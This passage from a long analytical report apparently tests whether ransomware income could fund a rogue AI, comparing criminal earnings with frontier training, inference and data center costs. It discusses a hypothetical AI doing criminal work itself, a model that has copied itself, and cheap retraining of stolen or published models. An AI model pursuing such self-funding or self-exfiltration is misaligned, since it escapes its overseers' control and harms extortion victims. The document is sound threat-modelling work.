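Nearly all of the gain comes from replacing affiliates, since replacing the core staff saves less than 2% of the ransoms. An AI could leave the brand and leak site to an existing group and work as its affiliate on 80/20 terms. It would keep about 58% of the ransoms after paying for access and inference and making the same allowance for seizures. Comparisons based on what operators earn today therefore understate what an automated attacker could keep from the same crimes.

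The calculation assumes that one AI actor can do work that many affiliates now share. Some human operators already both run a ransomware service and carry out attacks, on a small scale. Check Point Research's *Thus Spoke the Gentlemen* (2026) identified eight affiliate IDs in samples of The Gentlemen's software. One belonged to the group's administrator, who apparently also takes part in attacks.

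The $14.1 million for inference buys compute, unlike an affiliate's share, but that compute is used for attacks and negotiations. Only the retained money could pay for training a model or running copies for other work.

### How long the leading groups last

How much a group can accumulate depends on how long it survives as well as on its yearly income. LockBit operated for almost four and a half years before the police action, which is a long time for a ransomware group. ALPHV/BlackCat's income in FinCEN's data stops after about two years. TechRadar's *US Treasury offers cautious optimism as ransomware payments decline* lists both among the collapsed gangs, along with Black Basta. Together, the three had received about $785 million, or 37% of the payments in FinCEN's headline total.

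RansomHub, which accounted for 9.7% of attacks in one of ODNI's rankings for 2024, has also collapsed. Qilin has been active since at least October 2022 and Akira since March 2023, so both have lasted more than three and a half years.

Smaller groups disappear much faster. Of the 91 groups that claimed victims in the second quarter of 2026, 25 claimed none in the third. This follows from Pogorelec's figures, which show 117 active groups in the third quarter, 51 of which had not been active in the second. A new group called Orova listed 35 victims in August and two in September.

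Ransomware groups face threats from other criminals as well as police. In September 2026, someone using the name of the extortion gang ShinyHunters defaced Cl0p's leak site and demanded money and an apology. Partners also fall out over money. The founder of The Gentlemen was a Qilin affiliate who left over an unpaid commission of about $48,000, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026). Within a year of its first victims, the new group was almost as active as Qilin.

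LockBit's attempt to return shows how much a ransomware service depends on its affiliates. It relaunched in September 2025, about 19 months after the police operation, and reached fourth place in early 2026 with 163 claimed victims, but dropped out of the top ten in the third quarter. Researchers suggest that its affiliates had found new partners and had no reason to return. An AI working without affiliates would avoid this problem, but in a similar police operation it would still lose servers, money and any advantage that depended on police not knowing how it worked.

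The people behind a ransomware brand often keep working after it ends. According to the FBI advisory, Akira may have connections to Conti, and the operator of another group, Devman, had previously worked as an affiliate of both Conti and Black Basta. Brand lifespans therefore understate how long criminals stay in business. They are still a fair measure of how long one organization can collect a large income without interruption, because affiliates scatter when a brand ends and the new brand has to rebuild its reputation with victims.

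### Concentration in 2026

In the first quarter of 2026, the ten most active groups accounted for 71% of the victims on leak sites. Check Point Research saw this as a decisive turn towards consolidation after two years of fragmentation. But the share fell to 58% in the second quarter and 49% in the third, when groups outside the top ten accounted for a majority for the first time. So a single quarter's figures are not enough to show where the market is heading.

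The leading groups have been steadier. Qilin had 366 victims in the third quarter, 13% of the total, and The Gentlemen had 339, or 12% (Davison, 2026, *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3*). Akira, INC Ransom and DragonForce stayed in the top ten all year. No current group is as dominant as LockBit, which accounted for 20–30% of victims before its 2024 takedown.

Companies that respond to attacks report very different market shares for ransomware groups. No group accounted for more than 6% of Coveware's cases in the third quarter of 2026, and lone attackers together had as large a share as The Gentlemen. But Akira, Qilin and INC Ransom made up more than a third of Arete's cases in the first half of the year (Arete, 2026). Criminals who target large insured businesses will appear more often in some companies' caseloads than in others.

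These shares give another check on what a leading group earns. If ransomware brings in about $900 million a year and each group's share of that income matches its share of victims, a group with 13% of victims earns about $117 million a year, and one with 6% earns about $54 million. The higher figure is close to the yearly averages for LockBit and Akira.

### The test budgets against the evidence

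The $20 million budget is realistic for a leading operator. Before costs, Khoroshev's alleged $100 million over 56 months works out at $21 million a year, and a 15–20% share of Qilin's estimated $140 million would be $21–28 million. After the staff, server and seizure allowances used above, Khoroshev would have had about $17 million a year, so the budget is slightly high.

The $200 million budget is generous in most respects. It matches ALPHV/BlackCat's peak gross income as reported by US institutions. The group's worldwide income was probably higher, perhaps $275 million if US victims made up the same share as they did for LockBit. But the leading groups since then have taken closer to $115 million or $140 million a year. An operator that keeps 20% of ransoms would need $1 billion in ransoms to have $200 million before costs, which is more than Chainalysis traced for the entire trade in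 2025. An AI doing every job would need about $268 million in ransoms, and only the higher estimate for ALPHV/BlackCat is that large.

Sustaining that income would be harder still. An actor earning $268 million a year would pass LockBit's alleged lifetime total in less than two years. The $200 million budget therefore fits an exceptional year or two, and a rogue actor could not count on it for a decade.

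An AI could reach the smaller budget of $20 million a year much more easily than a human operator could. To keep that much, an AI doing every job would need about $27 million in ransoms from roughly 90 paying victims a year. BlackSuit, which was never among the five highest earners in FinCEN's data, averaged $24 million a year.

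## What frontier AI costs to train, run and house

Published costs for frontier AI range from about $40 million for the training run that produced GPT-4 to nearly $40 billion a year for one lab's compute. A top ransomware group could have afforded the GPT-4 run, but all the groups together could now pay for about a week of that lab's compute. The figures differ so much partly because they include different things and partly because spending has grown very fast.

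### A single training run

In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) used three methods to estimate costs for 45 models, each among the ten most compute-intensive of its time.

The first method charges a training run for the value its hardware loses along the way. AI chips lose value quickly because better ones keep arriving, at a rate the authors put at about 28% a year. Suppose one chip, with its share of the servers and network, is worth V when training starts and loses a fraction d of that value every hour. A run that uses N chip-hours (one chip working for one hour is a chip-hour) then costs

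V × d × N + electricity

By this method, OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $40 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. Gemini Ultra needed more computation but cost less, partly because Google makes its own chips and doesn't pay another company's markup. Those chips had also lost more than half their value before training began.

The second method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting a chip from a cloud company. Its estimates average about twice those of the first method, and the authors think they overstate what large developers pay, because those developers own their hardware or negotiate private deals. An actor renting at market prices would pay closer to the higher estimate, which is roughly $80 million for a model like GPT-4.

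The third method adds the cost of experiments, failed attempts and researchers' pay. Cottier and colleagues applied it to four models, including GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff pay, including company shares, made up 29–49% of the total, hardware 47–65% and energy 2–6%. A gang developing its own model would also need such staff. An AI system that could do the research itself would pay for inference instead of salaries.

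The estimates for individual models are rough. For models trained on chips that developers buy from companies such as Nvidia, the authors expect them to be right within a factor of three to four, so GPT-4 could have cost as little as $10 million or as much as $160 million. The trend is more certain, with the cost of frontier training runs growing 2.4-fold a year from 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1). AlphaGo Zero, the most expensive model of 2017, cost about $600,000. If the trend continued, the largest run of 2027 would cost more than $1 billion.

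None of these figures includes the full price of the hardware. The chips, servers and network that trained GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the charge for the run itself. An $800 million cluster that depreciates by 28% a year loses about $220 million in its first year, and a run of a few months accounts for only part of that. The developer uses the cluster for other work afterwards. A buyer with no other use for it and no way to resell it would bear the whole $800 million.

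Training costs now seem to be growing faster than the 2024 study found, at 3.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If the largest run cost $40 million in 2023, the largest in 2026 would cost about $550 million on the older trend and $1.7 billion on the newer one. Labs rarely publish the cost of individual runs, so both numbers are extrapolations from an uncertain starting point. If they are roughly right, the first billion-dollar run will come, or has come, around when Cottier and colleagues forecast.

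Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single training run in 2024. OpenAI's final training runs from that year's budget cost about half as much in total, across several models.

### Research compute beyond the final run

Final training runs took up only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, but that might have been peculiar to one company in one year. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, looked for the same pattern at MiniMax and Z.ai, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research compute when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. The companies did not disclose what their final runs cost, so Denain and Wu estimated those costs from the amount of computation each published model needed, the speed of the chips and a typical hourly price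 for renting them.

| Developer | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, the share drops to about 12%. Chips also sit idle more during experiments than during final runs, so final runs make up a larger share of the computation than of the spending.

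Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model takes between 1.2 and 4 times as much compute as its final run. The shares in the table imply a multiple of about 4 to 10. Part of the difference arises because the earlier range covers work towards one model, while the later figures cover all of a company's research, including models it never released.

A frontier company that spends $1 billion on a final training run probably spends roughly $10 billion on research compute. A company further behind should be able to skip many of the experiments by reading what others publish, training on the output of better models, or knowing that an approach works. MiniMax's higher share is consistent with this, and Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's model Claude. But Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and Denain and Wu think three companies are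 too few to settle the question.

Both Chinese companies spent close to the $200 million test budget on research compute. A very successful gang could therefore spend as much on research compute as a real but lagging AI developer, though far less than OpenAI.

### A lab's compute bill for a year

Anthropic's costs are the best documented because the company has filed to go public. According to the research firm Sacra, it recorded $9.863 billion of compute and infrastructure expense in the third quarter of 2026 and $18.808 billion over the first nine months, up from $4.381 billion in the same nine months of 2025. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent $433 million in all of 2023.

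Multiplying the third-quarter figure by four gives an annualized bill of about $39.5 billion, more than Anthropic has yet spent in any one year. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the bill for 2026 will be $28.7 billion.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments, which costs "significantly more" than similar compute under multi-year contracts. Part of the quarter's compute expense therefore reflects high prices rather than a large number of chips. The expense also covers general infrastructure and combines training with inference for paying customers. It is a good measure of what a frontier lab spends, but a rogue actor with no customers would not need to match all of it.

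Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, according to Quartz (2026). One monthly payment equals the ransomware income Chainalysis traced for all of 2023, the record year.

OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Because this is a commitment and not a reported expense, it is less certain than Anthropic's figures. In 2025 OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference. If it does the same in 2026, and final runs still take a tenth of research compute, it will spend about $2.5 billion on all its final runs. That is consistent with a cost of $550 million to $1.7 billion for the largest run.

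### A one-gigawatt data center

Developers describe the size of a data center by the electrical power it can use. The $38 billion building cost and $0.9 billion yearly running cost come from Epoch AI's model of a typical US site with one gigawatt for its computing equipment. In the model, the site belongs to a hyperscaler, a company such as Microsoft or Amazon that builds data centers on the largest scale, and is filled with Nvidia's GB200 servers. The site uses grid power, and the owner pays no sales tax on the equipment because most US states exempt it.

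Most of the running cost is electricity. In the model, the equipment uses 71% of its maximum power on average, cooling and other overheads add 14%, and a kilowatt-hour costs 8.34 cents:

1,000,000 kW × 0.71 × 1.14 × 8,760 hours × $0.0834 = about $590 million a year

The whole ransomware trade could pay that bill and have about $230 million left.

The building and its chips are much harder to afford. The simple estimate of $4.7 billion a year treats chips as if they lasted as long as buildings and treats money as free. Epoch AI instead uses a capital recovery factor, which is the yearly payment needed to repay each dollar, with a return to whoever supplied it, over the life of the asset. The factor is 0.24 for servers and networks and 0.13 for the building. Together with the total, these factors imply roughly $24 billion of computing equipment and $14 billion for everything else:

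0.24 × 24 + 0.13 × 14 + 0.9 = about $8.5 billion a year

The site's annual cost depends mostly on how long the equipment stays useful. It would be about $13 billion if the equipment stays useful for three years, and about $7 billion if it does for seven.

"Gigawatt" can also cause confusion because it may refer to server power or to a facility's total power, which includes cooling and other overheads. In its tracking of real sites, Epoch AI uses a cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, or about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power. A year of ransoms would buy 1.9% of a gigawatt by the server measure and 2.7% by the facility measure, so the choice of definition makes little difference here.

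OpenAI's spending offers a rough check on the cost model. Its capacity grew from 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, averaging about 1.25. At $8.5 billion per gigawatt, that would have cost $10.6 billion, but OpenAI's 2025 compute budget was around $17 billion. The budget should be higher than the estimate, because OpenAI rents nearly all its hardware and so pays for its providers' profits as well as their costs.

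Even with funding, a frontier AI data center takes about two years to build. The largest known one, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, more than the estimated 1.19 million H100-equivalents that Anthropic used across all sites at the end of 2025.

### Spending across the industry

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put the hyperscalers' expected capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion for the year. Epoch AI says AI capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year. Both totals are imprecise measures of compute because some of the money goes to leases, power contracts and capacity that will open later.

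These sums overlap with the labs' bills, so adding the two would overstate what the industry spends. When Anthropic rents chips from Google or Amazon, the cost of the chips appears in the owner's capital spending and again in Anthropic's monthly expenses.

Spending on AI chips has grown more slowly than the computing power sold. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to *Trends in AI*, while each dollar buys about 49% more performance every year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 shows that spending has grown about 1.7-fold a year. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing more than twice as fast, so ransomware income shrinks faster relative to this one leading lab's spending than relative to spending across the whole chip market.

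### The test budgets against these costs

| Cost | Amount | $20 million | $200 million | $820 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's final training run | $40 million | 50% | 5 times | about 20 times |
| Hardware that trained GPT-4 | $800 million | 2.5% | 25% | 103% |
| Largest run of 2027, minimum in the 2024 forecast | $1 billion | 2% | 20% | 82% |
| Anthropic's compute, annualized | $39.5 billion | 0.05% (4 hours) | 0.5% (2 days) | 2.1% (7.6 days) |
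| OpenAI's commitment for 2026 | $50 billion | 0.04% (3.5 hours) | 0.4% (1.5 days) | 1.6% (6 days) |
| One-gigawatt site, to build | $38 billion | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| One-gigawatt site, to operate for a year | $0.9 billion | 2.2% | 22% | 91% |
| One-gigawatt site, all costs per year | $8.5 billion | 0.2% | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| Hyperscalers' capital spending in 2026 | $700 billion | 0.003% | 0.03% | 0.1% |

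For the lab bills, the table shows how long each budget would last at the lab's rate of spending. If one actor collected all ransomware income and spent it all on compute, it could run a lab the size of Anthropic for seven to eight days a year. A top group's income in its best year would pay for just under two days, and a successful operator's share would pay for a few hours.

Uncertainty about criminal income makes little difference to this comparison. At the $3 billion ceiling for 2025, ransoms would cover 7.6% of Anthropic's annualized bill, or four weeks of it. The gangs would have to collect about 24 times their traced 2025 total to pay half the bill.

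The difference in dates matters more, because the table compares ransoms from 2025 with an AI bill from late 2026, which widens the gap. Epoch AI's estimates of Anthropic's training and inference costs for 2025 add up to $6.8 billion. Ransoms in the same year came to 12% of that, enough to cover about 44 days. No total exists yet for ransoms in 2026, but nothing suggests that they have grown nearly as fast as Anthropic's spending, so the 2% figure is a fair description of the present.

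The budgets come closer to covering a single training run than the other costs in the table. A run costs about $1 billion, which the largest budget nearly covers and the $200 million budget would cover a fifth of. An actor that wanted to produce one large model and already knew how could make up the shortfall with a few years' income. The shortfall becomes too large to make up only when the comparison also includes experiments, inference for customers and the next model.

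### When ransomware took in more than a lab spent

In 2023 ransomware gangs took in nearly three times what Anthropic spent on compute.

| Year | Ransoms | Anthropic's compute | Ransoms divided by compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $1.25 billion | $433 million | 2.9 |
| 2024 | $892 million | about $1.7 billion | 0.5 |
| 2025 | $820 million | about $6.8 billion | 0.12 |
| Third quarter of 2026, annualized | $820 million (2025 total) | $39.5 billion | 0.02 |

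The 2024 figure for Anthropic is an interpolation that assumes steady growth between 2023 and 2025. The company's figure probably passed the gangs' ransomware income during that year.

Nearly all of the change came from growth in Anthropic's spending. Ransomware income fell by about a third between 2023 and 2025, while Anthropic's rate of spending grew 91-fold from 2023 to the third quarter of 2026. Even if ransomware gangs had matched their record year, their income would cover only about 3% of Anthropic's current rate of spending.

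OpenAI ended 2023 with about 0.2 gigawatts of capacity. An earlier version of Epoch AI's data center model, which assumed the H100 servers common at the time, gives an annual cost of $10.8 billion per gigawatt. At that rate, OpenAI's year-end capacity would have cost around $2.2 billion a year, somewhat more than ransomware gangs took in.

Ransomware income could cover a larger share of the cost of frontier AI in 2023 than it can now. Ransoms paid that year exceeded the cost of the hardware that trained GPT-4, then the best-known frontier model, by $450 million. ALPHV/BlackCat alone received $180–200 million a year, enough for at least four final training runs like GPT-4's at the lower estimate of $40 million each, or two at the rental price. There is no evidence that any gang considered spending its money this way, and few criminals would have known how to use the hardware.

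This history affects how far we can rely on the second premise. Frontier compute costs far more than ransomware earns, but this became true only recently, because the labs' spending grew so quickly rather than because the gangs are poor. If that spending stopped growing, the gap would remain but stop widening.

### Why labs can spend more than they earn

Lawful income now pays for much of the cost of frontier AI. Anthropic and OpenAI together had annualized revenue of $105 billion by August 2026, up from $30 billion at the start of the year, according to Epoch AI (2026). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its compute and infrastructure expense, and its operations brought in $6.6 billion in cash over the first nine months of the year.

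Anthropic depends on outsiders when it orders compute years before it has the revenue to pay for it. Its signed purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo. That is about 13 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Google's cloud business accounts for $121.3 billion of the total commitments. Long contracts get Anthropic cheaper compute than renting at short notice, but suppliers agree to them only if they expect the customer to remain solvent for years.

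Investors provide some of the money in exchange for equity. Anthropic (2026) announced in May that it had raised $65 billion in one funding round, at a valuation of $965 billion. That is more than eleven times the total ransoms Chainalysis traced from 2019 to 2025, about $5.6 billion. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit by the end of September.

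Amazon, which rents compute to Anthropic, also invested $8.0 billion in the company between 2023 and 2025 through convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares), according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by capefearadvisors.

Anthropic plans to sell shares on the Nasdaq. The cover of its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's legal form, street address, chief executive and lawyers. Investors want to know whom they can hold responsible, and US law requires the company to tell them, whereas a ransomware gang stays in business by keeping these facts about itself secret.

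Borrowing shows even more clearly what a criminal lacks. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. The largest deal, for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, works as follows:

1. Anthropic signs a five-year lease for the chips.
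2. A company that exists only for this deal borrows up to $34.5 billion from investors, in about 16 stages as the chips arrive.
3. That company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic, whose payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can have the chips sold. The chip company Broadcom, which profits from the deployment, covers remaining losses on $30 billion of the debt, up to a limit.

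Most of the debt that Broadcom supports pays 5.75% interest. Investors also lent $4.5 billion without its support, at 8.5%. These lenders charge more partly because they are repaid last, so Broadcom's support lowers the rate by at most 2.75 percentage points. Similar arrangements raised about $15.2 billion for five data centers. Google promised to cover some of the losses if the tenant that rents them on Anthropic's behalf defaults.

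A gang could not get these terms by offering higher interest. The lenders rely on a lease that a court will enforce, hardware they can find and repossess, and a large company that stands to gain from the deal. Criminals who hide their identity and location can offer none of these. Their income would also be poor security for a five-year loan, because few ransomware brands have lasted that long.

Ransomware's closest equivalent to outside finance is the affiliate system, which lets operators expand without funding each attack themselves. That system cannot fund chips, so a criminal has to buy them from savings. At $820 million a year, saving enough for a one-gigawatt data center would take 46 years.

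The labs have to order compute before they know how much their customers will want, and Amodei has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much, Axios reports. Their suppliers' finances are also strained. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter. Epoch AI does not expect financing to limit frontier compute in the near term, but a loss of confidence among investors could shrink the labs' budgets without affecting the gangs' income. Even so, for the gangs' $820 million to equal a tenth of Anthropic's compute bill, the company would have to cut its spending by almost four-fifths, to $8.2 billion a year, which is still more than it spent in 2025.

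## How much computing a ransomware budget would buy

A frontier lab's compute bill would use up a year of ransomware income in about a week, but the same money still buys a large amount of compute in absolute terms. An actor that rents chips and runs them day and night for a year can afford

chips = budget / (hourly price × 8,760)

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, one H100 costs $21,900 a year. The three test budgets would then rent about 900, 9,100 and 37,000 H100s.

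### The rental price in late 2026

A price of $2.50 an hour is realistic mainly for a customer who signs a long contract. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the price of a one-year H100 contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

Prices without a contract vary much more. Narahari's *H100 Rental Price in September 2026*, a guide from the rental marketplace Akash that was updated in November, gives a range of about $2 to $12 an hour and cites a median near $3.39. The most expensive offers are eight-chip servers from the largest cloud companies. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025, updated October 2026) lists Amazon's price for blocks of time bought in advance as $5.97 per chip.

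| Price per H100-hour | Kind of rental | $20 million | $200 million | $820 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2.35 | one-year contract, March 2026 | 970 | 9,700 | 39,800 |
| $2.50 | assumed here | 910 | 9,100 | 37,400 |
| $3.39 | median without a contract | 670 | 6,700 | 27,600 |
| $5.97 | prepaid blocks from Amazon | 380 | 3,800 | 15,700 |
| $12.29 | most expensive large provider | 190 | 1,900 | 7,600 |

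At the median price, an actor would get about a quarter fewer chips than at the assumed $2.50. It might also struggle to find any, even from a seller willing to take its money. According to SemiAnalysis, on-demand capacity for every type of chip was sold out in early 2026, and existing customers would not give theirs up. The cheapest offers, some below $2, are for spare capacity that the provider can take back.

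Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that compute rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, most likely because of Anthropic and OpenAI. The labs' spending therefore raises the hourly rate even for an actor that only wants to run a finished model. In *Is a compute crunch coming*, Epoch AI expects a shortage to make frontier models more expensive to use and to move ordinary users to smaller, cheaper ones.

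The labs don't always get a low price. Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, worth up to $15 billion a year, covers a data center with about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. Counting only the first data center, the price would be $5.71 per H100-equivalent per hour. The second lowers the real price by an unknown amount, but Epoch AI thinks Anthropic may still be paying a large premium. A rogue actor renting at the median price might therefore pay no more per chip than a lab that needs capacity quickly.

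### Comparison with OpenAI and the world's chips

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, based on the total power of OpenAI's data centers, which the company disclosed, and assumptions about which chips they contain. The largest test budget would cover renting 2.2% of that compute, the $200 million budget 0.5%, and the smallest 0.05%.

OpenAI had about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 and 400,000 a year later. An actor with all of 2025's ransomware income could rent more than a third of the 2023 amount. With $3 billion, the ceiling for criminal income, it could rent 137,000 H100s, which is more than OpenAI had at the end of 2023.

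The largest budget's 37,000 chips would be 0.06–0.07% of the projected world total at the end of 2026. Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and perhaps 16 million of these were already running. Epoch AI finds that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and another year at that rate would bring the total sold to 66 million. A more cautious projection, in which yearly sales grow 2.5-fold, gives 53 million.

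A purchase of 37,000 H100-equivalents would be small relative to chip production. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of Google's TPU chips at 2 million H100-equivalents. At that pace, Broadcom ships 37,000 in less than two days.

However, 37,000 chips is a lot for a single site. Huawei's data center in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has an estimated capacity of about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of Colossus 2's. The largest budget would pay to rent more than a third as much computing as Horinger has.

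### From chips to working agents

The number of AI agents that a chip can run depends on the model. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, summarize an Epoch AI study of how many agents the world's new chips could support. They define an agent as one continuously running session of a model, like those behind current coding assistants. The study works in two steps:

1. Production of AI chips depends on the supply of high-bandwidth memory, so projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 give the number of chips that manufacturers could build.
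2. Multiplying this by the number of agents that one chip can run at once gives the total.

The number of agents is 1.9 billion for DeepSeek V4 Pro, an efficient open-weight model, and 30 to 60 million for Claude Fable 5, a frontier model from Anthropic, according to Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Converting these totals into agents per rented chip requires an estimate of how many chips run the agents. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025 to 20 million H100-equivalents, so about 13 million were added that year. If sales grow 2.5-fold each year, another 33 million will be added in 2026 and 83 million in 2027, for a three-year total of about 130 million. One H100-equivalent would then run about 15 agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, while one agent on Claude Fable 5 would need two to four H100-equivalents.

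At $2.50 per chip, an agent-hour costs 17 cents for the open-weight model and $5.40 to $10.80 for a model as large as Claude Fable 5. These costs assume the actor has the model's files. Nobody outside Anthropic can lawfully get the files for Claude Fable 5, so the higher range applies to an actor that has stolen a frontier model, or to a frontier model that has copied itself.

Everyone else pays Anthropic's much higher price for access. Li and Bye calculate that if 20% of the chips served paying customers at current prices, AI companies would earn $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year. The upper figure is about twice the lower one, as in the range for Claude Fable 5, so the calculation probably refers to that model. A fifth of 30 million agents, running for a full year (8,760 hours), would supply about 53 billion agent-hours, so $2.6 trillion works out to about $50 per agent-hour.

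| | DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips | Frontier-size model on rented chips | Claude Fable 5 at Anthropic's prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per agent-hour | about $0.17 | $5.40–10.80 | about $50 |
| Agents for $20 million a year | 13,000 | 210–420 | 46 |
| Agents for $200 million a year | 130,000 | 2,100–4,200 | 460 |
| Agents for $820 million a year | 550,000 | 8,600–17,000 | 1,900 |

OpenAI's own use of AI provides a check on the price of $50 per agent-hour. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. That would pay for 48 agent-hours, or two agents working around the clock, which is plausible for someone who runs several agents during the day and leaves some on overnight. Over 250 working days it comes to $600,000 a year, so the smallest test budget could give 33 people as much AI as the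 median OpenAI researcher uses, and the $200 million budget could do so for about 330. This supports the price used for a frontier model but doesn't test the much lower cost of running an open-weight one.

An agent running nonstop works 168 hours a week, 4.2 times as many as a full-time employee. The 13,000 open-weight agents would work as many hours as about 56,000 full-time employees, a far larger staff than that of any known ransomware gang; the Gentlemen's core team, for example, had roughly nine people.

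Hours are a poor measure of useful work, though. When Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its staff's work, none met the standard it expects of an employee. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026. Each of the 13,000 agents would therefore be somewhat weaker than a current frontier agent, and they would tend to fail at the same things.

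The agent counts for rented H100s are probably also too high. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. New chips therefore run more agents per unit of computing power than older ones such as the H100. If the counts were halved, $20 million would pay for about 6,700 open-weight agents.

Estimating from the computing speed of the human brain gives fewer workers still. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* considers the assumption that a brain performs 10^15 operations per second, which produces an estimate about 500 times lower than its main one. An H100 has almost exactly that peak speed, so the budgets would rent the equivalent of 900, 9,100 and 37,000 brains. Even by this count, a top ransomware group's budget would rent a workforce the size of a large company's. Nobody knows the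 right figure for the brain, though, and an AI agent may need far more or far less computation than a person for the same job.

### What the budgets could train

Denain and Wu convert a model's training computation into dollars with a formula that also works in reverse:

computation = (budget / hourly price) × 3,600 × peak speed × utilization

Here 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour, and utilization is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. They assume 15–35% for the main part of training. At the middle value of 25% and a price of $2.50, the test budgets buy about 7 × 10^24, 7 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 operations.

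The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. A training run of that size would cost about $28 million. An actor with $20 million a year could afford one only with utilization at the top of the range, while the $200 million budget would pay for seven.

A gang could afford the final training runs of MiniMax or Z.ai, but those companies used most of their research compute for other work. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, MiniMax's full research compute budget of $141 million would rent about 6,400 H100s for a year, and Z.ai's $216 million would rent about 9,900.

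MiniMax rents all its research compute from cloud providers. Z.ai also appears to rely mostly on outside services, and its $216 million figure excludes any research on hardware it owns. A developer can therefore produce competitive models without owning a data center, which matters for an actor that could never build one in secret.

Stewart puts annualized revenue in the autumn of 2026 at $0.8 billion for MiniMax and $1.8 billion for Z.ai, so MiniMax alone now takes in about as much as all ransomware gangs combined. Spending on the scale of the middle test budget was enough to start such a business, but both companies could also recruit openly, raise money from investors and sell to customers.

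Z.ai's more recent work shows how capable a lagging developer's models can be. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief* a controlled test in which its open-weight model GLM 5.3 autonomously produced working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each. Z.ai has probably spent much more on compute since mid-2025, so $216 million is not the cost of developing GLM 5.3. But an actor that wants those abilities doesn't have to pay to develop them, because Z.ai has published the model.

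### The cost of adapting an existing model

Giving a published model some further training costs much less than training a new one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations for each parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) and each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data. Suppose an actor takes a model that uses 50 billion parameters at a time and trains it on another 100 billion tokens:

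6 × 50 billion × 100 billion = 3 × 10^22 operations

At the price and utilization used above, this costs about $84,000. S-RM's average ransom of $296,000 would pay for it three times over.

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results, uses chips less efficiently than ordinary training because generating the text of each attempt leaves more of a chip's capacity idle. Denain and Wu model its chip utilization at about 1–10%. At 1%, the same amount of computation would cost $2.1 million.

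Experiments would add to the cost. If they cost nine times as much as the final run, roughly the ratio at OpenAI in 2024, the whole project would cost about $840,000 with ordinary training and $21 million in the least efficient case. The smallest test budget would easily cover the $840,000 but fall just short of the $21 million.

### What money does not supply

Training a model requires staff as well as chips. If 40% of a $200 million budget went to staff, about the middle of the range that Cottier and colleagues found, the remaining $120 million would rent about 5,500 H100s instead of 9,100. A gang would also have to recruit people with rare skills who could earn very high salaries legally.

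An AI system might avoid paying staff by doing the research itself, but it would then use some of its chips to run the agents doing that work. Stewart says frontier AI cannot yet automate AI research on Epoch AI's InnovationEval benchmark, so an AI actor in late 2026 would probably get less from each dollar of research compute than a company with good researchers.

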